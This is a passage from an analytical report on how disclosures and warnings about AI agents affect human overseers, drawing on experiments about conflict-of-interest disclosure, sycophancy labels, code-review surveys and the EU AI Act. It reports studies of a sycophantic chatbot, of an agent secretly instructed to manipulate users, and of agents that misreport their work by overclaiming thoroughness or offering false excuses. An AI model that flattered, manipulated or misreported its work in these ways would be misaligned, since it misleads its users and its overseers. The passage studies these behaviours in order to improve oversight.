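An overseer who checks only flagged outputs never learns how many errors the flags miss. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* therefore recommends reviewing a sample of the unflagged outputs. In the worked example, 20 random checks among the 80 unflagged outputs would find two errors on average, saving 40 units at a cost of 20.

A few clean checks prove little, however. If 20 randomly chosen unflagged outputs are all correct, the true error rate could still be as high as about 14%. The overseer would need about 59 clean checks in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, the point at which checking stops being worthwhile in the example. A developer who uses the same agent every day could reach that number over several weeks, but she would have to start again if a new version of the agent behaved differently.

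Requiring a person to approve the work does not ensure that anyone checks it. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 63 people after a short session with an AI tool for reviewing research literature, and 22 reported high or very high trust in its summaries without further human checking. These are self-reports, and people might behave differently if their own work depended on a summary.

An overseer can help prevent a disclosure from replacing a check by making her own judgement first. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) with 199 participants, which tested ways of making people think before they accept an AI's answer. These measures reduced overreliance where explanations had not, though they did not eliminate it. A developer could write down which parts of a change she considers risky before reading the agent's caveats, then check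 everything that either she or the agent flagged. The most effective measures were also the least popular, and with repeated use, reviewers may start entering meaningless answers to get past them.

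## Pressure to follow advice one distrusts

An overseer may read a disclosure, decide that the work is poor and still accept it because refusing would be awkward. In experiments, people did this with human advisors who had disclosed a conflict of interest. This pressure requires an advisor who could be disappointed or offended, so AI agents may create little of it themselves, although the people around them can. Warnings about AI have sometimes lowered trust without clearly reducing the AI's influence, but probably for reasons other than this pressure.

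### Choosing the worse prize

*The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments in which one person advised another on a choice between two lotteries. The first involved 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh. Half were "choosers", who could roll either die A or die B and win a prize that depended on the number. Die A had better prizes, including a $20 gift voucher, and 98% of people in a separate test preferred it. The other half were advisors, who each wrote a recommendation, handed it to a chooser along with the full list of prizes, and watched the chooser decide.

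Some advisors got a roll of their own whatever the chooser did, and 93% of them recommended die A. The rest got a roll only if the chooser picked die B, and most of them recommended B. In one group, these advisors had to copy out a statement explaining that they would get a roll only if the chooser picked B.

This disclosure raised the share of choosers with a conflicted advisor who picked die B from 42% to 76%. The choosers could see every prize, and on average they rated die A as more attractive. Among those whose advisor recommended B, disclosure lowered trust in the advice from 3.35 to 2.86 on a five-point scale, but it raised their wish to help the advisor from 3.03 to 3.44 and their discomfort at refusing from 2.57 to 3.14. Disclosure also left them less pleased with their choice.

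The effect appeared again when the prizes were larger, and when the advisor knew about a prize that the chooser could not see. The table covers choosers whose advisor recommended die B.

| Version of the experiment | Chose B, conflict not disclosed | Chose B, conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 53% | 81% |
| Larger prizes | 36% | 82% |
| Advisor knew more than the chooser | 64% | 87% |

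Leaving out the other choosers could bias the comparison if disclosure changed what advisors recommended. However, disclosure had no significant effect on their recommendations, and the results were similar when all choosers were included.

Even the larger prizes were modest. The prizes for die A were worth about $30 more in total than those for die B, or about $5 more per roll. People might resist the pressure if giving in meant releasing faulty payment code.

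Disclosure may also have eased the advisors' consciences. When a chooser picked die B, the advisor could privately choose either die for their own roll. Of the advisors who had disclosed their incentive, 62% took the better die A, compared with 33% of those who had not. This fits moral licensing, but only 50 advisors reached this stage, and a similar difference in the second experiment could be due to chance.

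### When a disclosed interest becomes a request

Sah and colleagues call the pressure to help the advisor the panhandler effect. People may give money to a beggar who asks them directly, yet cross the street to avoid being asked. An advisor who says "I gain if you choose B" can likewise seem to be saying "please choose B". Both people know the chooser has heard this, so refusing shows that she is unwilling to help.

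Generosity could also explain the choices. Choosers who picked die B gave up at most a few dollars on average and won the advisor a whole roll, so a kind person might pick it gladly. The researchers therefore ran two experiments in which every chooser knew about the conflict and had the same opportunity to help the advisor, but not all of them learned about the conflict from the advisor.

| Who disclosed the conflict | Chose B when advised to |
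|---|---|
| **Third experiment** | |
| The advisor | 84% |
| The researchers, privately | 52% |
| **Fourth experiment** | |
| The advisor | 92% |
| The researchers, and the advisor knew | 72% |
| The researchers, and the advisor did not know | 47% |

Trust in the advice did not differ significantly between the groups in either experiment. Learning about the conflict therefore seems to have reduced trust regardless of the source, while hearing about it from the advisor added pressure to comply. When the advisor did not know about the disclosure, choosers could refuse without seeming unhelpful.

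The researchers asked choosers who learned of the conflict privately not to mention it to the advisor. This request may have hinted to choosers that they should disregard the advice. These two experiments also had no group without disclosure, so they cannot show whether disclosure by an outside party removes the whole effect.

The fifth experiment tested privacy and a chance to reconsider. Some choosers decided after the advisor had left. Others decided in front of the advisor but could change their minds once the advisor had left. If a chooser picked die B, the advisor later received a $5 voucher by email.

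| When the chooser decided | Chose B, conflict not disclosed | Chose B, conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| After the advisor had left | 15% | 59% |
| In front of the advisor | 28% | 88% |
| Final choice, after a chance to reconsider | 28% | 50% |

Privacy reduced compliance, but disclosure still had a large effect. Choosers knew that the advisor would eventually find out, and some may have sincerely wanted to help. Letting choosers reconsider shrank the effect of disclosure to a difference that could be due to chance. But this comparison included only 49 choosers, too few to show that the effect had disappeared.

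These changes in behaviour are stronger evidence of social pressure than the choosers' reports of it. Choosers described their feelings only after choosing, so some may have justified a choice they regretted by saying they felt pressured.

### Fear of seeming to distrust the advisor

Insinuation anxiety is the worry that rejecting advice will imply that the adviser is corrupt. A patient could turn down a clinical trial for many reasons, but once her doctor discloses a referral fee, her refusal may look like an accusation of bias. This worry differs from the panhandler effect, in which the listener fears seeming unhelpful. A patient may feel no duty to raise her doctor's income but still hesitate to imply that the doctor is corrupt.

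In 2019 the same three researchers reported four experiments on insinuation anxiety. In the first, 112 people listened to a recording of a doctor recommending a clinical trial and imagined being the patient. When the doctor disclosed a referral fee, trust fell from 4.02 to 3.68 on a five-point scale, and worry that he would think the patient saw him as biased rose from 2.41 to 3.13. Participants were about equally likely to say they would follow the advice with or without the disclosure.

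In the second experiment, with 785 people, it made little difference whether the doctor appeared to disclose voluntarily or because the law required it.

| Average on a five-point scale | No disclosure | Doctor disclosed | Clinic disclosed on a printed sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.91 | 3.41 | 3.32 |
| Insinuation anxiety | 2.28 | 2.73 | 2.54 |
| Wish to help the doctor | 3.10 | 2.70 | 2.70 |
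| Likelihood of following the advice | 3.73 | 3.14 | 2.89 |

Anxiety rose while the wish to help the doctor fell, which supports treating the two pressures as distinct. Participants were less likely to say they would follow the advice when the clinic made the disclosure than when the doctor did. The difference in anxiety between these two groups was small and could be due to chance.

In these imagined consultations, disclosure either left compliance about the same or reduced it. The fourth experiment involved a real choice on a ferry between Connecticut and Long Island, where a man offered 253 passengers $5 to complete a short survey. They could then take the $5 or enter a cash lottery that paid between nothing and $10, with an average of $4.72. The man earned 50 cents for each passenger who chose the lottery.

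| What the man said about the lottery | Chose the lottery |
|---|---|
| No advice | 8% |
| Recommended it | 20% |
| Recommended it and mentioned that it carried some risk | 17% |
| Recommended it and disclosed his bonus | 42% |

Disclosing the bonus roughly doubled compliance, even though it lowered trust. The researchers suggest that people who only imagine a situation underestimate how uncomfortable refusing would feel. Choosing the lottery also cost passengers just 28 cents on average, so they could avoid that discomfort for little money.

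The ferry experiment provides stronger evidence that disclosure can raise compliance than that insinuation anxiety caused the increase. Across all passengers, the rise in anxiety fell just short of statistical significance. Compliance rose from 15% to 47% among women, but not among men (32% without disclosure and 29% with it). Women also reported more insinuation anxiety and more pressure to help the advisor, so either could have contributed. The same man advised every passenger, so the difference between women and men may not hold with other advisors.

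The warning about risk is the closest equivalent in these experiments to an agent's disclosure of uncertainty, and it did not increase compliance. It described the lottery's risk without mentioning what the man stood to gain, so it gave passengers no reason to think that refusing would disappoint or accuse him.

### Which pressures could arise with AI

None of these experiments involved an AI advisor, so we can only infer how they apply to AI agents. The fall in trust probably carries over, since it depends on information about the advisor's incentives, but the social pressure is less likely to. A coding agent earns no commission when a developer accepts its change, and she has little reason to worry about insulting it. She also usually decides at her own screen and can often reverse her decision later, so she already has privacy and a chance to reconsider.

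The pressure also depends on the type of disclosure. The note "I did not test the payment path" gives the developer no reason to do the agent a favour. A shopping agent's disclosure that its operator earns a commission does reveal an interest in the customer's choice, but the operator is not watching her decide, so she will probably find it easier to refuse than the ferry passengers did.

The pressure could return through the people around an agent. A vendor's engineer may be sitting beside the developer during a product trial. Her manager may have chosen the tool and may read her reasons for rejecting its work. A colleague may have instructed the agent and submitted the result under his own name. If his change comes with a note that nobody tested the payment path, sending it back could imply that he was careless. This would resemble insinuation anxiety, with the colleague in the advisor's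 place.

The same note could also make the advice easier to reject, because the developer can point to the missing test without criticising anyone's judgement. People have no such polite excuse when a human advisor discloses a conflict of interest, because the conflict itself is embarrassing to mention. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the colleague was responsible for the test.

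A deadline adds a different kind of pressure by making it harder to check or reject an agent's work, whether or not the agent discloses anything. So if a developer accepts doubtful work the night before a release, that does not show that the disclosure backfired.

Researchers could test for social pressure by giving reviewers the same flawed changes with and without a disclosure, and varying whether the submitter would learn who rejected them. If disclosure raised acceptance only when the submitter would find out, social pressure would be the likely cause. Teams could then try the remedies that worked for human advice: having software generate the disclosure from the agent's log, having reviewers record their first decision privately, and allowing time to reconsider before release.

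### A warning label on a flattering chatbot

Even when nobody is waiting for their answer, people can remain influenced by an AI they trust less. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines sycophancy, an AI's tendency to flatter and agree with users even when they are wrong. In the study, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified.

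One group saw no label. The others saw one of three banners above the chat throughout the conversation:

- The basic label stated, "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- The sycophancy label warned that the chatbot might validate users even when they were wrong.
- The impact label added that such behaviour has harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The basic label, a generic disclaimer, had no detectable effect on any measure. The table shows how the other two labels changed people's answers, in standard deviations, compared with no label.

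| Measure | Sycophancy label | Impact label |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived objectivity of the chatbot | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that they had been in the right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.06 | −0.01 |

Only the changes in the first three rows were statistically significant. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the labels changed how people saw the chatbot without reliably reducing its influence, and warn that such labels may give a false sense of protection.

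The experiment shows clearly that the labels were weak, but less clearly that they affected trust more than influence. The labels reduced people's belief that they had been in the right by almost as much as they reduced the chatbot's perceived objectivity, although only the second change was statistically significant. The researchers had decided in advance that 0.15 standard deviations was the smallest effect that would matter. The confidence intervals for these two labels include reductions of up to about 0.2 in the belief in being right, so a useful effect remains possible.

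These results resemble those of the die-roll experiments because trust fell and people still followed the advice. But disclosure of a human advisor's conflict made people more likely to comply, while the labels left the chatbot's influence about the same. The chatbot also had nothing to gain from the user's decision, and the researchers' explanations do not involve a wish to please it or fear of offending it:

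- The labels may affect people's considered opinion of the chatbot, while its influence works through feelings of being understood and cared for, which the labels did not change.
- People may accept that a chatbot flatters users in general but doubt that it is flattering them.
- A label may make people think they understand how the system works, which other research has linked to greater reliance on AI advice.

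The experiment did not test these explanations against one another. People may also discount advice too little, as the estimators in the house-price experiment did.

### Exposing manipulation as it happens

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) found that warnings about specific replies had a much larger effect. In the study, 488 people asked an AI agent for advice on a topic such as managing money. The agent had secret instructions to steer them towards a harmful aim, such as taking high-risk financial decisions.

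About half of the participants used an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice interrupted the conversation to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag appeared beneath each reply that used a manipulative tactic. Participants could open the reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, along with the tactic's name, how it might affect them and the hidden incentive it might serve.

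Participants rated how true they thought a statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Their ratings moved an average of 15.3 points towards the agent's aim without DISARM and 3.3 points with it. Participants also trusted the agent's good intentions less with DISARM, at 3.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.02 without it.

DISARM lowered participants' trust in the agent's intentions by 0.84 standard deviations and their intention to act on its advice by 0.52. The second effect was smaller, but still much larger than any effect of the sycophancy labels.

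The sycophancy labels and DISARM's warnings both appeared outside the AI's replies, so an outside source alone cannot explain why DISARM worked better. DISARM also gave more specific information, interrupted the conversation and revealed the agent's goal. The tasks differed too, and people may find it easier to reconsider a belief about investing than to admit that they treated a friend badly. Smith and colleagues tested all of DISARM's features together, so the study does not show which ones helped.

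DISARM also used information that an overseer would normally lack. The agent planned its tactic and hidden incentive before writing each reply, and the interface displayed that plan. When the researchers tried to detect manipulation from the text alone, an AI classifier barely agreed with human annotators, who agreed only moderately with each other. DISARM's result therefore shows what accurate disclosures could achieve, much like the puzzle study, in which researchers hedged answers they knew were wrong.

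Even with accurate warnings, participants often went along with the agent. About 40% of their messages showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged its motives. Participants whose messages more often showed no resistance tended to change their beliefs more, though they may have been easier to persuade in the first place.

The warnings may also have made participants more suspicious of AI in general. By the end of the study, after the researchers had told everyone the agent's aim, both groups trusted AI assistants less than before. The belief that assistants have their users' interests at heart fell further among those who had used DISARM. An overseer who works mostly with honest agents could be worse off if warnings about one manipulative agent lead her to reject good work from others.

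### What code reviewers say they would do

Code reviewers say they are far less willing to accept doubtful work from AI than from people. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-authored changes. The researchers asked respondents what they would typically do if part of a change was probably not wrong, but they could not verify it in the time available.

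| Typical response | Human author | AI author |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the change and document the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Ask for specific evidence before approving | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Ask another reviewer | 11.0% | 16.5% |
| Block the change until someone resolves the uncertainty | 19.4% | 43.9% |

The remaining respondents said it varied. The question was about the reviewer's own uncertainty, so the survey does not show how reviewers would respond to a caveat from the agent. It does suggest that many would not consider a written note of the uncertainty enough to justify approving AI-authored work.

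Their other answers help explain why. When asked what most often convinces them to approve a change, 41.0% chose tests of the risky behaviour for human authors, compared with 23.8% for AI authors. The share who relied on their own reasoning about critical cases was 28.5% for human authors and 55.2% for AI authors. In written comments, 158 respondents described AI-authored changes as harder to approve. Of these, 47 mentioned the lack of an accountable author or difficulty discussing the change with one, and 25 mentioned weak or misleading evidence. One wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code."

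These answers may exaggerate the difference, because the question about AI always followed the question about human authors on the same page, which invited respondents to contrast the two. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a similar survey in which reviewers were less willing to accept AI-authored changes without further explanation, even when the changes had passed automated tests. It treats the differences as upper bounds, partly because the question about AI always came second.

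Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept proposed code revisions, some labelled as human-written and others as AI-written. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions. Developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

Practice may also be less strict than the surveys suggest. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites research finding that most AI-authored changes receive no review, and other work describing a trend towards approving changes with little scrutiny. The people who answered the surveys may be more careful than most, or they may overestimate how strict they would be. People imagining a consultation with a doctor also predicted that disclosure would make them no more likely to comply, but the ferry passengers, who faced their advisor in person,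 complied more. A reviewer who says she would block an uncertain change might still approve it when a colleague is waiting and the release is due that evening.

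## When a disclosure earns credibility or shifts responsibility

A reviewer may approve doubtful work because a release is due, even though the agent noted, "I did not test the payment path". A manager who later reads the note and the approval may assume that the reviewer weighed the risk and accepted it, even if she barely glanced at the note. This is an example of false legitimacy, in which people treat work as properly reviewed, or its source as honest, because of a disclosure that did not improve the decision. A disclosure can create this impression by making the agent seem more credible, or by making the overseer seem to have taken on the risk. Unlike a reduction in the overseer's own checking, false legitimacy can mislead people who never see the work.

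### When disclosure suggests expertise

*Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) reports a field study and five experiments on blogs. In several of the experiments, people aged 18 to 24 read a post about making a small flat seem bigger, in which the blogger praised an apartment-search website. Some also saw a statement in large bold type that the website had paid her to review it. These readers trusted the blogger more than the others did, mainly because they thought she had more expertise. They were also more inclined to take her advice, although the statement gave them no information about whether the advice was good.

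The effect depended on how much attention readers paid. Fewer than half of those who saw the statement could recall it afterwards. Asking readers to write down their thoughts about the statement made the post less persuasive, but often no less persuasive than it was without a disclosure. The field study covered more than 150,000 posts on leading fashion and beauty blogs. The 346 posts that disclosed a sponsor drew more positive comments, but bloggers chose when to disclose, so those posts may have differed in other ways.

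Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel (2016) found a similar effect when advisors disclosed a professional bias. They analysed more than 250 recorded consultations in which surgeons told men they had early prostate cancer, for which surgery and radiation have similar survival rates. Some surgeons mentioned that their training biased them towards surgery. Six months later, 71% of their patients had chosen surgery, compared with 26% of the other surgeons' patients, although the two groups' preferences had not differed significantly beforehand.

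In a follow-up experiment, about 450 men watched an actor play the surgeon. The disclosure raised the share choosing surgery from 65% to 74%, a much smaller difference than in the real consultations. In the disclosure, the actor also reminded viewers that, as a surgeon, he knew more about surgery than radiation, which is a direct claim of expertise. Similarly, an agent that says it is better at writing database code than payment code could make its database code seem more credible, even if it wrote that code poorly.

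### The disclosure penalty

Disclosure can also damage the reputation of an advisor who has done nothing wrong. *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) calls this the disclosure penalty and reports six experiments on it with 1,766 people. In the first, 374 participants chose between two investment portfolios, each a lottery decided by a die roll. Portfolio A paid $17 on average and portfolio B paid $13. A financial advisor recommended A to everyone, but told some participants that he would receive a $10 bonus if they chose it.

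The disclosure raised the share who wanted a different advisor from 14% to 33%, even though the advisor had recommended the better portfolio. Some participants could see every possible prize and so could judge the advice for themselves. In this group, 13% of those who read the disclosure chose the worse portfolio, compared with 4% of those who did not read it.

Sah and Feiler argue that people judge the advisor's character as well as the advice, asking what kind of person would accept such a bonus. Later experiments tested this explanation by changing who gained from the advice and where the bonus came from.

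| Situation | Wanted a new advisor, no disclosure | Wanted a new advisor, disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice that earned the advisor a bonus | 14% | 33% |
| The same, with disclosure worded as voluntary | 27% | 50% |
| Poor advice that earned the advisor a bonus | 32% | 56% |
| Good advice that cost the advisor a bonus | 19% | 20% |
| Good advice that cost the advisor a bonus (repeat) | 14% | 18% |
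| The same, with a statement that the advisor had no control over the bonus | 14% | 7% |

When the advisor gave up a bonus to recommend the better portfolio, disclosure made no detectable difference. Sah and Feiler think evidence of the sacrifice cancelled out the suspicion caused by the bonus. Requests for a new advisor fell from 18% to 7% when participants were told that the researchers had set the bonus. Without disclosure, 14% requested a new advisor. The difference between 14% and 7% could be due to chance, but participants rated the advisor whose bonus was explained as significantly more trustworthy than one who disclosed nothing.

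Participants knew almost nothing else about the advisor and could freely ask for a new one. People with a long relationship or few alternatives may react differently. In a field experiment by Rose, Sah and colleagues (2021), the Cleveland Clinic sent letters to just over 1,900 patients before their appointments. Some letters disclosed that the patient's doctor had a financial relationship with industry worth at least $20,000, and the rest were ordinary appointment letters. The disclosure had no significant effect on trust or on missed and cancelled appointments, although 57% of the patients who received it knew about the relationship when surveyed afterwards.

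### What could decide the effect for an AI agent

Sah and Feiler attribute the difference between their results and the blog results to attention. Their participants had little to read apart from the disclosure and probably thought about it, while the blog readers were thinking about decorating. This fits the finding that reflection weakens the effect on perceived expertise. But attention may not explain all of the difference, because readers may take a sponsor as a sign of success in a blogger and a reason for suspicion in a financial advisor.

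If attention does matter, a caveat near the end of a long report could make an agent seem thorough, while the same caveat shown alone before approval could make the developer doubt the agent. The reason given for skipping a test could matter too. "I had no access to the test payment account" gives an outside cause, whereas "I did not test the payment path" leaves the developer to guess whether the agent was careless. The developer might not penalize the agent for a gap with an outside cause, but should check that explanation against the log, because a model trained on people's ratings could learn to offer such excuses even when they are false.

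These predictions come from research on conflicts of interest, and the penalty may be weaker for gaps in the work than for commissions. Researchers could test this by giving reviewers the same code change with no caveat, a caveat inside a long report, or a caveat shown alone. They could measure how willing the reviewers are to keep using the agent and how many other faults they accept.

A team that penalizes agents for admitting gaps could choose the wrong one. In OverclaimBench, GPT-5.6 luna admitted far fewer gaps than Claude Opus 5 but left files unread in more runs. A team that read only the reports might conclude that luna was more thorough.

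### When a warning replaces a repair

Disclosure can also reduce the pressure to fix the problem it reveals. Loewenstein, Sah and Cain (2012), in *The Unintended Consequences of Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, make this argument about medicine. Many American doctors earn more when they order more tests and procedures. Disclosure costs less than changing how doctors are paid and requires little regulation, so it appeals to people across the political spectrum. Once doctors disclose their conflicts, the profession may feel it has met its obligation and leave the payments in place. Loewenstein and colleagues describe this as moral licensing by a whole profession and call it perhaps the most significant likely pitfall of disclosure. Cain and Banker call disclosure's tendency to displace other efforts "perhaps the most consequential" of its unwanted effects.

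Neither article measures how often this happens. To show displacement, researchers would need to find that conflicts lasted longer under disclosure rules than they would have without them. Still, the argument identifies an effect that most disclosure experiments cannot detect, because the experimenters fix the advisor's incentives in advance.

The same could happen with software. Suppose a fault in a coding agent will cost its customers a total of $D$, and its provider will bear a share $s$ of that loss through refunds, legal claims and lost business. If repairing the fault costs $F$, a provider that considers only money will repair it when

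$$s\times D>F$$

Suppose a fault would cause a loss of $100,000, of which the provider would bear 40%, and a repair would cost $30,000. Leaving the fault in place would cost the provider $40,000, so it makes the repair. Suppose instead that the provider can publish a warning. Customers work around the fault, which reduces the total loss to $60,000, including their extra effort. The warning also weakens their claims against the provider, so its share falls to 20%. Leaving the fault in place now costs the provider only $12,000, so it has no financial reason to spend $30,000 on a repair. The warning helps customers avoid some of the harm, but together the customers and the provider lose $30,000 more than a repair would have cost.

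If the provider's share had been 20% from the start, the provider would not have repaired the fault even without the warning, and the warning would have saved $40,000. So whether the warning does harm overall depends on whether it prevents a repair that would otherwise have happened.

Disclosure can also increase the pressure to repair a fault. Loewenstein and colleagues report that carmakers changed their designs after rollover statistics were published, and that food-borne illness fell in Los Angeles after restaurants received public hygiene grades. In both cases, customers could compare competitors and switch. In the earlier example, if a warning led enough customers to leave that the provider bore 60% of the remaining loss, leaving the fault in place would cost it $36,000 and the repair would be worthwhile again. Published rates of false or incomplete reports could allow a similar comparison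 between agents, which a caveat in one agent's report does not.

Loewenstein and colleagues still support disclosure. They consider it a patient's right to know whether a doctor benefits from a recommendation, and think policy should focus on making disclosure work. In their 2011 review, they likewise call disclosure "inherently desirable" because people deserve accurate information when they make decisions. This argument is persuasive for AI agents, because a developer who does not know about the untested payment path cannot decide whether to test it. The risk of displacement is a reason not to count the note as a repair. A team could show the note to the reviewer and file it as an open fault, with a named person responsible for closing it.

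### Going beyond "AI can make mistakes"

Generic disclaimers are especially likely to create false legitimacy, because a company can display one everywhere without learning or revealing anything about a particular output. Detailed warnings might help people more. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment on health chatbots with 500 American adults.

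The comparison group of 116 people saw only the words "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of the chat window. The other 384 first read a series of cards. Each risk card described a risk, gave an example of a health conversation and explained what was wrong with the chatbot's answer. The researchers divided these participants into four groups by varying two features of the cards:

- The risks came either from a general list of problems with language models or from a list specific to health.
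- Some groups also read cards about how language models work, such as how they generate text from probabilities.

Everyone then viewed the same five ChatGPT conversations, on diabetes, depressed mood, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating. Average trust in AI for health information was 3.13 on a five-point scale in the comparison group and 2.73 among those who had read the cards, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Describing health-specific risks lowered trust more than describing general ones. Explaining how the models work had no statistically significant effect.

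Participants' confidence in deciding when to use AI was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had expected the cards to increase confidence. In written comments, many participants concluded that they should be careful and verify important information, but few explained what they would verify or how. One participant was not personally concerned because they already knew about the risks, which suggests that familiarity with a warning can become a reason not to worry.

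The effects also varied by person and task. In the comparison group, people who did worst on a two-question test about AI trusted it most and were most confident about when to use it. The cards brought their answers closer to those of people who knew more. In an exploratory analysis, only participants who knew more about AI became more confident after reading the cards. The cards also made people less inclined to prefer AI to a web search for medical questions and for help with a disability or health condition. People preferred AI for emotional companionship whether or not they saw the cards.

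Zhou and colleagues measured trust and confidence, not whether people relied on the right answers. Participants never had to accept or reject an answer, so lower trust could mean they would avoid more errors, ignore more good advice, or both. Higher confidence is not necessarily an improvement either, since the least knowledgeable people began with the most confidence. Every group saw a disclaimer, so the experiment cannot show whether "AI can make mistakes" has any effect. The generic label in the study of flattering chatbots had no detectable effect.

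### Who gets the blame after a warning

If the developer approves the untested payment path and customers are overcharged, the agent's provider can point to the note. It is harder to establish whether other people would blame the developer more because of the note. The closest experimental evidence, reported in a 2011 review by Loewenstein and colleagues, is that people judged misleading advice less unethical when a disclosure came first. This only partly supports the idea that responsibility shifts, because it shows that the advisor received less criticism but not that the person who followed the advice received more.

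Participants in Zhou and colleagues' health-chatbot study disagreed about responsibility. Some blamed users for sharing too much or leaving out important details. Others expected the AI system to step in, for example by telling people to consult a doctor. One participant wrote that "no one has yet decided who is liable if the AI is wrong". These comments were about AI risks in general, and the researchers did not ask about a user who had ignored a specific warning.

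Researchers could describe the same harmful error to different groups and ask each to divide the blame among the reviewer, her employer and the agent's provider. The descriptions would vary in whether the agent gave no warning, a generic disclaimer or a note naming the untested part, and in whether the reviewer had time to test that part. If a generic disclaimer shifted as much blame to the reviewer as the specific note did, providers would have little incentive to write specific notes. If people blamed her equally whether or not she had time to test, the warning would protect the provider from blame even when she could not have acted on it.

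A warning gives an overseer a fair chance to prevent an error only if she can act on it. With the note about the payment path, she knows what to test, but she also needs a test account, enough time and the authority to delay the release. If her employer gives her ten minutes to review four files, the employer should keep much of the responsibility for a missed error, whatever the agent disclosed.

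### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the companies that provide high-risk AI systems and on the organisations that use them ("deployers"). High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness, so the duties would not normally cover a coding agent that works on an online shop.

Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. According to the European Commission's summary of *Article 13*, providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's capabilities and performance limitations. This information includes the system's intended purpose, accuracy and robustness. Recital 72, which explains the purpose of these rules, links transparency to helping deployers meet their own obligations.

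Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard, override or stop it. A written warning is therefore not enough if the overseer has no practical way to intervene.

Article 9 of the Act's 2024 text also requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and to control those they cannot eliminate. Informing deployers is an additional duty, so a provider cannot meet Article 9 merely by disclosing a fault it could feasibly have fixed.

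None of these duties applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as machinery. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the standards, on quality management for AI providers.

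Once the standards exist, the law will presume that a system that conforms to them meets the corresponding requirements. This could create false legitimacy if the standards specify what instructions must contain but don't require evidence that the instructions help overseers. Article 13 requires information that is complete, correct, clear and relevant to deployers. A provider could satisfy that with an accurate list of limitations that overseers read once during their training and never use when deciding whether to accept an output.
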